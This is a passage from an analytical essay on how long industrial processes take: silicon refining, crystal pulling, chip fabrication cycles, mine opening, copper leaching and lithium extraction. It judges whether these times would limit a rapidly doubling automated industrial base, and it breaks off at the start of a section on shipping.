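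| Assembling panels, or packaging and testing chips | Under a day | Two to four weeks |

The times for smelting, slicing, cells and packaging are round figures for ordinary plants.

### Rods and granules

Electric furnaces turn quartz into silicon that is about 99% pure, which is still far too impure for solar cells or chips. In the standard refining method, the Siemens process, a plant reacts the ground-up silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane. This liquid boils at 31.8 °C, so it is easy to distil, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Production Processes*. The plant then passes the vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over thin silicon rods that an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C. The vapour breaks down on the rods and deposits silicon, which is called polysilicon because it consists of many small crystals.

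The polysilicon rods start at 20 millimetres across and grow to 150 to 180 millimetres. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study for the polysilicon maker Wacker, gives growth rates of up to 1.9 millimetres an hour for solar silicon and about one for chip silicon, which needs smoother and more even rods. If these rates refer to the diameter, a 180-millimetre rod takes three and a half days to grow for solar panels and almost a week for chips. The solar time falls within the three to five days that AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, gives for a run of up to 3.7 tonnes.

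In an 84-hour run, the average kilogram of silicon spends about 31 hours on the rod, because the rod gains silicon faster as it thickens and its surface area grows.

Hotter rods grow faster, but the gains shrink as the temperature rises. In *Deposition reactors for solar grade silicon* (2015), Ramos, Filtvedt and colleagues ran a laboratory reactor at three temperatures. The rod grew 62% faster at 1,100 °C than at 1,000 °C, but only 15% faster at 1,150 °C than at 1,100 °C. If the surrounding gas also gets too hot, silicon forms in the gas instead of on the rods, so plants have to keep the reactor walls cool. The rods radiate heat to those walls for the whole run, so slower growth uses more energy per kilogram. Brailovsky and colleagues estimate that deposition takes 35 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram at the solar rate and 66 at the chip rate.

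A fluidised-bed reactor grows silicon on small silicon particles, suspended in a rising stream of hydrogen, instead of on rods. Silane, a gas made of silicon and hydrogen, breaks down on the particles at 600 to 800 °C. A kilogram of one-millimetre granules has over 200 times the surface area of a kilogram of 150-millimetre rod, so the reactor can produce silicon quickly even if the layer on each granule thickens slowly. Operators can also withdraw finished granules continuously, as PV Tech's *FBR polysilicon technology* notes, whereas a rod reactor has to stop after every batch.

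Switching from rods to granules would help a growing industrial base more by saving energy than by saving processing time. Solar-grade silicon took an average of 54.5 kWh per kilogram in 2024, including purification and other steps. In a sunny place, 500 watts of panels produce about 2.4 kWh a day, so they need 23 days to return that electricity. Rod deposition now takes 35 to 45 kWh per kilogram. Ramos and colleagues cite estimates of 4 to 16 kWh for fluidised beds, which make granules, although the estimates differ in which steps they count. The saving would equal 8 to 17 days of the panels' output, much more than the 31 hours that silicon spends on a rod.

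Granules from fluidised beds are less pure than rods. Ramos and colleagues considered them acceptable for solar cells if the plant controls temperature and dust well, but doubted they would suit chips. Even the lowest chip grade in the Chinese standard allows only about a seventeenth as many phosphorus-type impurities as solar silicon. Fluidised beds nevertheless supplied 15% of solar polysilicon in 2024, up from 2% in 2020, according to Brailovsky and colleagues. The Chinese producer GCL has stopped making rods (PV Tech's *GCL backs FBR over Siemens process to ‘remain competitive’*).

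Chip makers can afford to keep using rods because they need so little silicon. A finished 300-millimetre wafer contains about 130 grams, so even allowing for large losses, the electricity for its polysilicon costs a few dollars. A finished leading-edge wafer sells for $20,000 to $30,000, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*.

### Pulling a crystal

Most solar cells and nearly all chips need wafers cut from a single crystal, which manufacturers grow by the Czochralski process. They fill a quartz crucible with polysilicon and melt it at about 1,412 °C, which takes many hours for a large charge. Then they dip a seed crystal into the melt and pull it slowly upward while rotating it. Silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its crystal pattern.

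Touching the seed crystal to the melt creates dislocations, which are faults in the pattern of atoms. Operators remove them by first growing a neck only a few millimetres thick, where the faults run out to the surface. They then pull more slowly until the crystal widens to its full diameter, and speed up to keep the diameter steady. At the end they taper the crystal to a cone, because lifting it off abruptly would cool the end so suddenly that new dislocations could spread up the crystal. The crystal then cools for several hours before anyone can handle it.

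Growing the long middle part of the crystal takes most of the time. A solar crystal puller on sale in 2013 ran at 1.1 millimetres a minute, or up to 1.5 with a cooler around the crystal (pv magazine's *Czochralski-Puller* (2013)). A crystal 2.85 metres long would take 43 hours at the lower speed and 32 at the higher. Solar producers now aim for about 1.6 to 1.8 millimetres a minute. Crystals for 300-millimetre chip wafers typically grow at around half a millimetre a minute, so two metres take almost three days.

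### Limits on pulling speed

The crystal can grow only as fast as it carries away the heat of freezing, so the fastest possible pull is:

v = k·G/(ρ·H)

where k is the crystal's thermal conductivity near its melting point, G is the temperature gradient in the crystal just above the melt, ρ is the density and H is the heat given off per kilogram. For silicon, the speed in millimetres a minute is about 0.32 times the gradient in degrees per millimetre. A gradient of three degrees per millimetre allows about 0.95 millimetres a minute, and five degrees allows 1.6. Active coolers work by making the gradient steeper.

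Wide crystals cool more slowly because heat has farther to travel to the sides. If a crystal loses heat only by radiating from its sides, its maximum pulling speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its diameter, so a 300-millimetre crystal grows about 18% more slowly than a 200-millimetre one. The wider crystal still produces over 80% more silicon per hour because its cross-section is more than twice as large. Growers also pull wide crystals more slowly to limit the stress from uneven cooling, according to Fraunhofer CSP's *300 mm Silicon Mono Czochralski Crystals*.

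Faster pulling also bends the boundary between crystal and melt upwards in the middle. If it bends too far, the crystal can twist out of its cylindrical shape or form dislocations that spoil the single crystal, and operators then have to melt it and start again. Simulations of 210-millimetre crystals suggested that twisting becomes likely once the boundary bends by more than about 20 millimetres. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of High Pulling Rate on the Distribution of Point Defects*, simulated a 300-millimetre solar crystal pulled at 1.6 millimetres a minute and found that the boundary bent by 33 millimetres, which they judged safe. Both figures are about a tenth of the crystal's diameter, so a limit in millimetres probably does not carry over from one size to another.

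Silicon crystals for chips have a stricter limit on growth speed. In 1982 the physicist Vladimir Voronkov showed that the type of defect in a crystal depends on v/G, the ratio of its growth speed to the temperature gradient where it solidifies. Above a critical value, missing atoms dominate and gather into tiny voids as the crystal cools. Below it, surplus atoms dominate and form larger faults that do more harm to circuits. The critical value is about 0.13 when v is in millimetres a minute and G in degrees per millimetre, although published estimates vary. Heat removal allows a ratio of up to 0.32, so a crystal nearly free of both defects has to grow at about 40% of the maximum speed, or about 0.4 millimetres a minute with a gradient of three degrees per millimetre.

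Solar cells tolerate voids better, so solar producers can pull crystals much closer to the heat limit. Chip wafer makers can also pull faster if they accept the voids and then grow a thin, clean layer of silicon on each wafer, which adds a step.

### Recharging and larger crucibles

Pulling the crystal faster doesn't shorten the time spent on melting, seeding and cooling. If the 2013 machine makes a 200-kilogram crystal and needs 24 hours for everything except the main pull, it produces about 72 kilograms a day at 1.1 millimetres a minute and 86 at 1.5. A 36% faster pull therefore raises output by only 20%.

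Many solar producers now add fresh silicon to the hot crucible between crystals instead of cooling the furnace each time. If this cut the other steps to ten hours per crystal, output would rise to about 115 kilograms a day. Furnace parts also last longer because they go through fewer cycles of heating and cooling, according to *Cz Monocrystalline Silicon Production*. Some producers also feed in silicon while they pull the crystal, and granules are convenient for this. But most impurities tend to stay in the liquid rather than enter the crystal, so they build up in the melt with every recharge and eventually lower crystal quality.

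Pullers have become much more productive. Soon after 2003, an improved solar puller could make up to two kilograms an hour, or 48 a day, from a single charge, according to *Czochralski Silicon Crystal Growth for Photovoltaic Applications*. The manufacturer Linton claims over 200 kilograms a day for a recent model (TaiyangNews' *Linton’s New N-type Smart Crystal Puller*). At that rate, 27 pullers running all year could supply a factory making a gigawatt of panels a year. The largest crystals now weigh up to a tonne, according to PVA TePla's *Czochralski Process*. A small industrial base might still prefer smaller machines, because a tonne of silicon in a furnace isn't yet generating power.

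### Solar cells and thin films

After the crystal cools, wire saws slice it within hours into wafers about 0.13 millimetres thick. The solar cell factory roughens the surface to trap light, adds impurities to create an electric field, coats both faces and prints the metal contacts. Some of these steps take an hour or two in a furnace, but each furnace holds many hundreds of wafers. Cells need only about a dozen main steps because the same few layers cover the whole face and there are no fine patterns to line up. A wafer can therefore go through the line in less than a day.

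An industrial base that doubles every year grows about 2% in the ten days it takes to turn quartz into a panel, so the delay adds about 2% to the effective amount of the earliest inputs. If the base doubles every month, the delay adds 26%. Making the polysilicon for a panel uses as much electricity as the panel generates in 23 days, so reducing the silicon or electricity needed per panel helps more than shortening the chain.

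Thin-film panels need no wafers. Manufacturers of cadmium telluride panels deposit a layer a few thousandths of a millimetre thick directly on glass and finish a panel in a few hours, but they need tellurium, which is scarce. In a later part of his series, Binder designs a panel that uses perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. He plans for each panel to last only one year. He calculates that a few doublings of world power production with such panels would use up today's known reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater could supply more iodine. Perovskites have not yet proved durable outdoors, and nobody makes panels like his at scale.

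### Four months in a chip plant

Chip makers build circuits by repeating a cycle. They deposit a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern through a mask, etch the pattern into the film and clean the wafer. An advanced chip needs roughly 80 masks and over a thousand steps. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per mask, or 80 to 120 days for such a chip.

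Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reports a typical cycle time of 120 days for chips of the 2-nanometre generation, the most advanced in production. The figure comes from a presentation by Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to start mass production in 2027. Kazunari Ishimaru, a Rapidus executive, has also said that an advanced wafer takes nearly six months. Rapidus plans to compete on speed, so it has a reason to describe its rivals as slow.

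Inventory at TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, provides a rough independent check. The company held 74 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2025, according to a transcript of its results call published by VectorShift (2025). If costs build up evenly as a wafer moves through the plant, the average unfinished wafer has incurred half its final cost. The average cycle would then be about 148 days even if all the inventory were unfinished wafers. TSMC's older chips take less time to make, so 120 days or somewhat more is plausible for its newest chips, while six months looks high.

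Binder's assumption of 90 days therefore seems too short for the newest chips and about right for those a few generations older. The difference is small in an industrial base that doubles every year. Even if the plant committed all inputs on the first day, the longer cycle would add 26% to the cost of a chip, compared with 19% for a 90-day cycle.

### Waiting inside the plant

Wafers spend little of those four months at the most expensive machines. Before TSMC's 3-nanometre chips went into volume production, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that each wafer would need 30 to 35 exposures in an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and that a plant with ten such machines could make about 15,000 wafers a month. That output implies about half an hour of machine time per wafer for all the exposures. Other steps, such as growing or depositing films in furnaces, take longer, but wafers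 spend much of the cycle waiting.

Some of the waiting comes from handling wafers in groups. Wafers travel in lots of 25, so while a machine works on one, the other 24 wait. Furnaces that process over a hundred wafers at a time can't start until several lots have arrived. Rapidus intends to process wafers one at a time at every step. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024) shows a simulation from 2000 in which this cut the cycle by about 40%, and by about 60% with lots of 13 wafers. A 60% cut would bring 120 days down to 48, close to the 50 that Rapidus promises. Single-wafer machines can cost more and process fewer wafers per hour, so the plant would need more of them (Tom's Hardware, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*).

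Plants already rush a few urgent lots, called hot lots, by moving them to the front of every queue. Rapidus promises 15 days for these, or about four and a half hours per mask. Its first test lot suggests this will be difficult. The company started the lot on 16 June 2025 and had working transistors on 10 July, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). The article gives the time as 12 days, but the dates are 24 days apart, and a transistor test does not require all the layers of wiring above the transistors. A plant also cannot make every lot a hot lot, because hot lots save time by overtaking other lots.

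A plant needs spare machines to shorten the queues for all its wafers. In a simple queueing model, waiting time is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time that the machines are busy. Suppose machines are busy 85% of the time and a 120-day cycle consists of 30 days of processing and 90 days of waiting. Adding 21% more machines would reduce u to 70%, waiting to 37 days and the cycle to 67 days.

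Whether the spare machines are worthwhile depends on how fast the base is growing. Money spent on a wafer is tied up for about half the cycle on average, so the spare machines would free it roughly 26 days sooner. In a base that doubles yearly, this is worth 5% of the wafer's cost, which is less than the extra machines would add to that cost. In a base that doubles monthly, it is worth about 45%. The four-month cycle is thus partly a result of slow growth, which makes idle machines more expensive than waiting wafers.

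### Older designs and silicon carbide

Older designs have fewer layers. By Ishimaru's figures, the 3-nanometre generation uses 6.5 times as many extreme ultraviolet masks as the 7-nanometre one. Chips at 28 nanometres, in production since about 2011, use none and need around 40 masks in all, so they take perhaps 60 days to make. The average dollar spent on one would then wait 30 days less than it does for a 120-day chip. In a base that doubles monthly, the older design is cheaper if it needs less than twice as much manufacturing for the same computing work, but in a base that doubles yearly, it can need at most about 6% more.

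28-nanometre chips need several times the wafer area and much more electricity for AI computing than more advanced chips do, so they would fail this test even with monthly doubling. Motor controllers, sensors and simple processors gain little from smaller transistors, so an automated industrial base could use older designs for these and keep its most advanced plants for AI.

After the last layer, factories test the wafers, cut them up and package the chips. Adding the small metal bumps that connect a chip to its package takes four days on TSMC's prototype runs, according to Europractice (2025), which organises shared runs for universities and small companies.

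Power converters for solar farms and electric cars increasingly use silicon carbide, which switches high voltages faster than silicon and wastes less energy. Silicon carbide does not melt at ordinary pressure, so manufacturers heat the powder to over 2,000 °C and let the vapour settle on a seed crystal. The crystal typically thickens by a few tenths of a millimetre an hour. At 0.3 millimetres an hour, it takes over a week to grow 60 millimetres, which a silicon crystal growing at a millimetre a minute does in an hour.

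For silicon carbide, the small output is a bigger problem than the wait. A crystal 200 millimetres across and 30 thick weighs about three kilograms and takes roughly a week to grow, including heating and cooling. A modern solar puller makes 1,400 kilograms of silicon in that time. More furnaces would solve this, but the base would have to build them. Binder therefore uses silicon switches in his solar design. Because they switch more slowly, the converter needs a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy, which adds about an eighth to the converter's total weight by his figures. That small increase in weight is worth accepting to avoid such a slow process, although the silicon switches also waste some electricity.

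### Whether chips would limit growth

Readers of Binder's first post disagreed with him about chips. One had assumed that doubling advanced chip output was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doing so every year with current technology would be hard. On balance, this reader thought the problem was unlikely to prevent fast growth, but wanted to see the analysis.

Binder replied that his model describes an economy already arranged for fast growth, not one that starts from today's factories. In that economy, chips make up a small share of the capital even if AI needs far more computing than he assumes, and the base can offset long production times by running more plants. He admitted that he had not examined chips in detail and could have missed a problem because his data combine them with other products. The reader still doubted that more spending could speed up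 such a large expansion of so complex an industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit after several doublings instead of at the first.

Part of the disagreement is about the starting point, because today's industry would first have to build more chip plants and the machines for them. Chip makers can expand on several sites at once. TSMC, for example, aims to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips at five facilities in the first year, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes as unprecedented. But each facility took years to prepare, so this doesn't settle whether output could double every year.

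The larger uncertainty is how much computing an automated worker needs. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. That is roughly $3,300 per worker replaced, compared with about $200,000 of other plant, equipment and infrastructure per American worker. If AI needed ten times as much computing, the computing would cost about a sixth as much as this other capital, and at 65 times it would cost about the same. Both cases are plausible because Binder's estimate comes from a comparison with the human brain whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude.

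The supply of lithography machines leads to a similar result. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1,500 wafers per machine per month, one year's 48 new machines could produce about 860,000 wafers annually. If each wafer yields 50 good AI chips, that is enough for servers to replace about 700 million workers every year on Binder's assumption, ignoring the separate wafers needed for memory. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, the figure would be seven million, and chips would limit growth long before steel or concrete did.

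Even on Binder's assumption, the four-month cycle would rule out the fastest growth. By his later figures, computing hardware would take about ten days to do as much computing as went into making it, ignoring other inputs. If all of that computing had to be done 120 days before the hardware was finished, the base could double no faster than about every 45 days. A 50-day cycle would lower that limit to 26 days.

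## Opening new mines

Quartz for silicon is common enough to quarry at the surface. Copper, nickel and gold are rarer and often lie hundreds of metres down. Mining analysts usually put the time to open a new mine at about 16 years, but digging takes up only a small part of that. Where geologists have already mapped the ore, machines working around the clock could reach a shallow deposit in weeks and a deep one in roughly one and a half to three years.

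### Sixteen years from discovery to production

The 16-year figure comes from S&P Global, a data company that tracks mining projects. In *From Discovery to Delay*, its analyst Manalo (2026) averaged the time from discovery to production for 232 mines discovered since 1990. The 203 that had opened by 2025 took 14 years on average. The other 29 have completed feasibility studies, which assess whether a mine would be profitable, but are not yet producing. They average nearly 30 years from discovery to their expected opening dates.

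An earlier S&P study splits the time into phases. Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, give these averages, in years, for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023:

| Phase | All 127 mines | Gold | Copper | Nickel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 11.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Wait for the decision to build | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Construction to start-up | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
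| Total | 15.7 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 |

The table has no separate rows for permits and finance because they overlap with the first two phases. Manalo (2023) puts permitting at seven to ten years in the United States and around two in Canada and Australia. Manalo (2024) attributes the wait between studies and construction to raising money and obtaining construction permits. Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine opened in 2018, 32 years after its discovery. Its feasibility study was finished in 2011, but the partners had trouble securing funds.

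The choice of mines can raise or lower the averages. The 2023 study used only mines with recorded dates for each milestone, and it left out some satellite deposits, which tend to open sooner because they share the roads and plant of an existing mine. The 2026 study included only mines discovered from 1990 onwards, so any that opened in the 1990s took ten years at most. That selection partly explains why, in Manalo's comparison, today's unopened projects take five times as long as mines did in the 1990s. Bonakdarpour and colleagues give an average of 29 years for the United States, but only three of their 13 American mines have opened, and those three took 13 years. They assumed that projects with no opening date would open in 2030. The National Mining Association, which lobbies for American mining companies, supported the study.

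These averages are all longer than the physical minimum. International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper* reports averages of roughly ten years in Laos and 34 in Zambia for the same international sample, although some countries have only a few mines. The fastest of the 127 mines took six years, including exploration and paperwork, so the physical minimum for a mine like that must be shorter.

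Exploration takes a long time partly because most searches fail. Fewer than 0.1% of prospected sites become productive mines, according to the World Gold Council's *How gold is mined*. An automated industrial base could search many sites at once, and it could start with deposits that companies have already drilled, such as the 29 unopened mines. At a new deposit, geologists use the results from earlier holes to choose where to drill next, so four rounds, each with two weeks of drilling and two weeks of analysing samples, would take about four months however many drills were available.

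### Stripping cover rock

Open-pit miners remove the rock above the ore in horizontal steps called benches, often 15 metres high. The walls must slope to avoid collapsing, so the pit is much wider at the top than at the bottom. To uncover a patch of ore 300 metres across at a depth of 200 metres, with walls at 45 degrees, miners have to move about 100 million tonnes of rock. A large electric shovel digs roughly 25 million tonnes a year, so four shovels would take about a year.

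Extra shovels can work side by side on the upper benches, but miners have to open the benches in order. For each one, they cut a ramp down, drill, blast and dig until there is room to start the next. If that takes three weeks, the 13 or so benches take about nine months, and using more than about six shovels would not make the work faster. If the ore were 1,000 metres down, the same pit would contain nearly 40 times as much rock, so miners usually go underground for ore that deep.

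### Ramps and shafts

Trucks can drive down a ramp, which typically drops one metre for every seven metres of length. Reaching a depth of 200 metres therefore takes about 1.4 kilometres of tunnel, and reaching 1,000 metres takes about 7 kilometres.

Crews normally drive a tunnel by repeatedly drilling holes in the face, loading and firing explosives, clearing the rock, and bolting steel mesh to the roof and walls for support. *Development in deep, hard rock mines* (Morrison, Akerman and Parsons, 2014) reports that Canadian tunnels advanced by an average of 7.3 metres a day in 2001 and less than four by 2011, partly because deeper, more highly stressed rock needs more support. Each cycle takes about 16 hours, at least eight of them for support, and crews often lose the day's other eight hours to moving equipment and other delays. Without those delays, they could finish one and a half cycles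 a day instead of one.

Morrison and colleagues proposed steel canopies that would let one team drill while another installs support behind it. In simulations that also included faster loading of explosives and continuous removal of rock, a tunnel 4.5 metres square advanced by 8.6 metres a day, compared with 5 metres using ordinary methods. The researchers had not yet tested the canopies underground.

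A vertical shaft is one-seventh as long as a ramp to the same depth. The crew sinking it has to leave before every blast and wait for the air to clear, which slows deep shafts in particular, according to Australian Resources Review's *Understanding rock behaviour under stress key to effective shaft sinking*. Robots could return as soon as the rock stopped falling.

CIM Magazine's *Record-breaking Ukrainian shaft sinking crew* (2008) gives a typical shaft-sinking rate of 90 to 110 metres a month by the end of the 1960s. The Ukrainian crew set the record of 401 metres in May 1969. A South African crew sank 381 metres in a month in 1962, but with far more workers than European or North American crews used. Modern rates are mostly closer to the typical 1960s rate than to these two. International Mining's *JCHX breaks China’s shaft sinking rate record at Shaling gold mine* reports 154 metres in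 the best month of 2019, and Modern Mining (2023) quotes a contractor who reached 105 metres with 54 people, only five or six of them below ground.

Machines that cut rock without explosives have reached similar speeds in soft ground. According to CIM Magazine's *Evolution of shaft sinking*, two of these machines at a potash mine in Belarus averaged 2.2 metres a day through ground that engineers had frozen to keep water out, and more than five metres a day below the frozen section. The machines' cutting tools cannot handle hard rock.

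These rates give the following times, without the work of setting up:

| Way down | Rate | To 200 m | To 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp at the recent Canadian rate | 4 m a day | 11.5 months | 4.8 years |
| Ramp at the best simulated rate | 8.6 m a day | 5 months | 2.2 years |
| Shaft at an ordinary rate | 100 m a month | 2 months | 10 months |
| Shaft at a fast modern rate | 150 m a month | 6 weeks | 7 months |
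| Shaft at the record rate | 401 m a month | 2 weeks | 2.5 months |

Nobody has kept up the record rate for a whole shaft. In the 1950s, a potash shaft in Saskatchewan took 28 months to reach 1,052 metres, or about 38 metres a month. At the Jansen mine, also in Saskatchewan, crews started the first of two 1,000-metre shafts in December 2012 and the second five months later. They did not finish excavating both until April 2019, after a geological problem stopped work and very hard rock slowed it. Before sinking begins, a shaft needs a foundation, a tower and hoists, which might take three to six months. Freezing wet ground can add several more months.

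### Working on several faces at once

A shaft is dug from its bottom, where only a few machines fit. Sinking a second shaft doesn't get the first to its full depth any sooner, but it speeds up the work that follows, because crews can drive tunnels towards each other from both shafts.

Morrison and colleagues calculate that a five-kilometre tunnel would take about 1,600 days at 3.1 metres a day. Digging from both ends would halve this. A shaft in the middle would add two more faces to dig from and cut the time to about 400 days, plus the time to sink the shaft. Faster tunnelling would cut it to 145 days.

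Once a mine has many tunnels, a drilling machine can move to another face while other machines clear the first. According to the sponsored article *'Aussies the best', says gold major, and they prove it again*, one drilling crew at the Jundee gold mine in Australia made 754 metres of tunnel in a month this way, and the whole site made almost 1,800. The crew averaged about 25 metres a day, several times what it could do at a single face.

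Later shafts can also be dug faster once there is a tunnel beneath them. In raise boring, a crew drills a narrow pilot hole down to the tunnel, attaches a wide cutting head at the bottom and pulls it upwards, so the broken rock falls into the tunnel. Byrnecut's *Raising Australia Sets a Record!* (2023) describes a 703-metre pilot hole that took 324 hours. A contractor quoted by MechChem Africa (2022) finished a raise-bored shaft at South Africa's Zondereinde mine in 31 months and estimated that drilling and blasting from the top would have taken five to seven years. Miners could therefore sink one shaft from the surface at a new mine and raise-bore the rest.

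Drilling can also make a small shaft without any access from below. In the 1960s, drillers at the American nuclear test site in Nevada made holes 1.8 metres wide and nearly 1,300 metres deep, some in as little as seven months. Small robots could go down such a hole to start tunnelling, but the hole would be too narrow for bringing up much ore.

### Letting the ore collapse

Large, deep ore bodies often suit block caving. Miners blast out a thin horizontal slice, called the undercut, beneath the ore so that the rock above breaks up under its own weight. The broken ore falls through funnels called drawbells into tunnels where machines collect it.

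An undercut can safely advance only so fast. *Benchmarking and its application for caving projects* (Ross, 2018) reports that most successful undercuts advance eight to ten metres a month. If the face moves too slowly, the stress ahead of it damages the tunnels below, and if it moves too fast, it can set off strong tremors. Faces wider than 400 metres have invariably had serious problems, and the successful ones were under 300 metres. Ross therefore expects an undercut to cover 2,500 to 3,000 square metres a month. More robots could not safely speed up a single face, although a very large ore body may have room for a second one some distance away.

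The ore starts to cave by itself once the undercut is large enough. In fairly strong rock, the undercut might need to be a square 120 metres on a side, which would take about five months. Ross cites measurements that suggest the cave then grows upwards by 15 to 90 metres a month, depending on the rock. Miners must not draw ore faster than the cave grows, because that would leave an air gap beneath the roof, and a sudden collapse could then drive a blast of air through the mine. Weakening the rock in advance sometimes helps the cave to grow.

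Drawbells are easier to speed up. Each needs 30 to 50 days of work, but many are still unfinished after three to six months because crews and concrete deliveries get in each other's way. Ross considers four a month typical and five good. At Australia's Northparkes mine, crews fired 20 in one month, but only because they had already done nearly all the preparation. Ross warns that no single rate carries over well from one mine to another.

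A 300 by 300 metre cave would need 30 to 36 months of undercutting, with output rising as the cave grows. The owner of Indonesia's much larger Grasberg cave planned to reach full output in 2024, about 20 years after starting the access tunnels.

### Heaps of copper ore

Some ores release their metal slowly even after mining. In heap leaching, a mine piles crushed copper ore several metres high on a plastic sheet and trickles dilute sulphuric acid through it. The acid dissolves the copper, and a plant recovers it from the liquid with an electric current. Oxide ores typically release 70% to 85% of their copper in two to six months. Some sulphide ores, which need bacteria to help dissolve them, take about a year. Chalcopyrite, the most common copper mineral, often releases less than 30% because a film forms on it and slows the reaction.

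Acid has to diffuse into each lump of ore and dissolved copper has to diffuse out, so lumps half the size need about a quarter of the time. But ore crushed too finely clogs the heap. Grinding the ore to sand and stirring it with acid in tanks takes hours and can recover over 90% of the copper from oxide ores. Grinding uses about 12 kilowatt-hours per tonne of ore, or around 2,400 kilowatt-hours per tonne of copper if the rock is 0.5% copper.

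If the average kilogram of copper leaves the heap three months after the ore goes on, the delay adds about 19% to the effective cost of mining and crushing in a base that doubles every year. That may be too little to justify the tanks. In a base that doubles every month, the delay makes that cost eight times as high. Sulphide ores have another fast route, which already supplies most of the world's copper. Plants grind the ore, and air bubbles lift the copper minerals out of the water within an hour or so, usually recovering 85% to 90% of the copper. The concentrate then goes to a smelter.

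### Lithium ponds and direct extraction

Much lithium comes from salty water beneath South American deserts. Producers pump this brine into ponds and let the sun evaporate it for 12 to 18 months, while unwanted salts settle out. They typically recover 40% to 60% of the lithium.

The evaporation rate determines how much lithium each hectare of pond produces, while the pond's depth determines how long the brine takes to concentrate. If water one metre deep loses three millimetres a day, it evaporates in 11 months, and water half a metre deep takes half as long. Ponds half as deep with the same total area would produce as much lithium while holding half as much brine. Producers would have to keep the floors more level and clear out the salt more often, but robots could do this work cheaply.

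Direct lithium extraction avoids evaporation ponds. A plant runs the brine through a material that picks up lithium and leaves most other salts behind, then washes the lithium off with water or acid. This takes hours, and pilot plants commonly recover 70% to 95% of the lithium. Those figures come largely from the companies, and many laboratory tests used simplified brines. The washing can need a lot of fresh water where water is scarce, and the lithium comes out so diluted that the plant has to concentrate it. The material also wears out. If operators pump the used brine back underground in the wrong place, it can dilute the brine they have yet to extract.

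In a base that doubles every year, an 18-month wait multiplies the effective cost of spending at the start of the process by 2.8. With monthly doubling, the factor would be about 260,000, so evaporation ponds would be useless. But lithium production doesn't depend on ponds even today. Australia accounts for over half of world production, according to Bonakdarpour and colleagues, mostly from hard rock that plants can crush, roast and treat with acid in a few days.

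### Ways round slow mines

Existing mines can expand faster than new ones can open because they already have access to the ore. More shovels, trucks and working faces would raise output if the ore-processing plant could keep up. Companies already prefer to expand existing mines. S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that only 21% of exploration money goes to finding new deposits, a record low, and warns that this could cause shortages later. An automated base would face the same problem if it emptied its existing mines first.

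An automated industrial base could also use metals whose ores lie near the surface. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, often sits under a few metres of soil. Half a kilogram of aluminium conducts as well as a kilogram of copper, but the wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section, so motors and transformers get larger. Smelting that half kilogram takes about seven kilowatt-hours. Sodium can replace lithium in batteries, though sodium batteries usually store less energy per kilogram.

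Scrap could supply some metal at the start. The world's roughly 1.5 billion vehicles contain about as much steel as mills produce in eight or nine months, though their owners would have to give them up. Scrap can't sustain growth, because an industrial base that doubles every year was about a thousand times smaller ten years earlier and so has very little old equipment to melt down.

Metal stockpiled in advance could cover the gap until new mines open. Suppose demand for copper doubles every year while existing mines keep producing at today's rate. If new mines take one year to open, the shortfall adds up to about five months of current output. If they take two years, the shortfall is 2.3 years of output, or over 50 million tonnes. Stripping cover rock and sinking shafts before anyone needs the ore would reduce the stockpile needed, and would cost less than mining all the metal early.

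### Time to first ore

The physical ranges below are for a deposit that geologists have already explored, with no permit delays, machines that work around the clock, and an ore-processing plant built at the same time as the mine.

| Mine type | Work that has to go in sequence | Time to first ore |
|---|---|---|
| Surface deposit under 20 m of cover | Clearing and stripping about 4 million tonnes | 3 weeks to 3 months |
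| Deposit 200 m down | Opening 13 benches, or driving a 1.4 km ramp and then tunnels into the ore | 7 to 15 months |
| Block cave 1,000 m down | 3 to 6 months of set-up, 5 to 10 of sinking, 6 to 12 of tunnelling and 4 to 5 of undercutting | 18 to 33 months |

The tunnelling time for the block cave is the least certain figure, because it depends on how soon crews can open extra faces around the bottom of the shaft. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies about a kilometre down, and geologists found it in 1995. Its final environmental impact statement won approval in March 2026, and Manalo reports that the mine may not open until the mid-2030s. Even at the slow end of the range, digging would take less than a tenth of the roughly 40 years from discovery to opening.

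If an industrial base doubled every year and spread its spending evenly over the work, the delay would make a block cave effectively 1.8 to 3 times as expensive. If the base doubled every month, the factor would be about 20,000 even for a cave that took 18 months, but only 1.3 to 3.4 for a surface deposit. A base growing that fast would have to rely on surface deposits, existing mines and stockpiles.

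## Shipping and dispersed supply chains

Chile ships much of its copper across the Pacific as ore concentrate for smelting, and the metal may then cross another ocean or two inside a motor or a machine. Each crossing takes weeks. A container spends roughly half of that time in yards or waiting for a ship, and better organisation could shorten these delays. Sailing time is harder to cut because the power a ship needs rises steeply with its speed.

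### Days in motion and days of waiting

The freight company Flexport (2026) tracks containers from the day the goods are ready at a Chinese factory to the day they leave the destination port. In early August 2026, the median was 37.6 days to the West Coast of the United States, 66.1 days to the East Coast and 57.6 days to northern Europe. The table splits these totals and adds other modes of transport. Sailing times assume 17 knots for container ships and 12.5 knots for ore ships (a knot is one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, an hour). The remaining entries are round figures for ordinary operations.

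| Route | Days moving | Days in ports, customs and queues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
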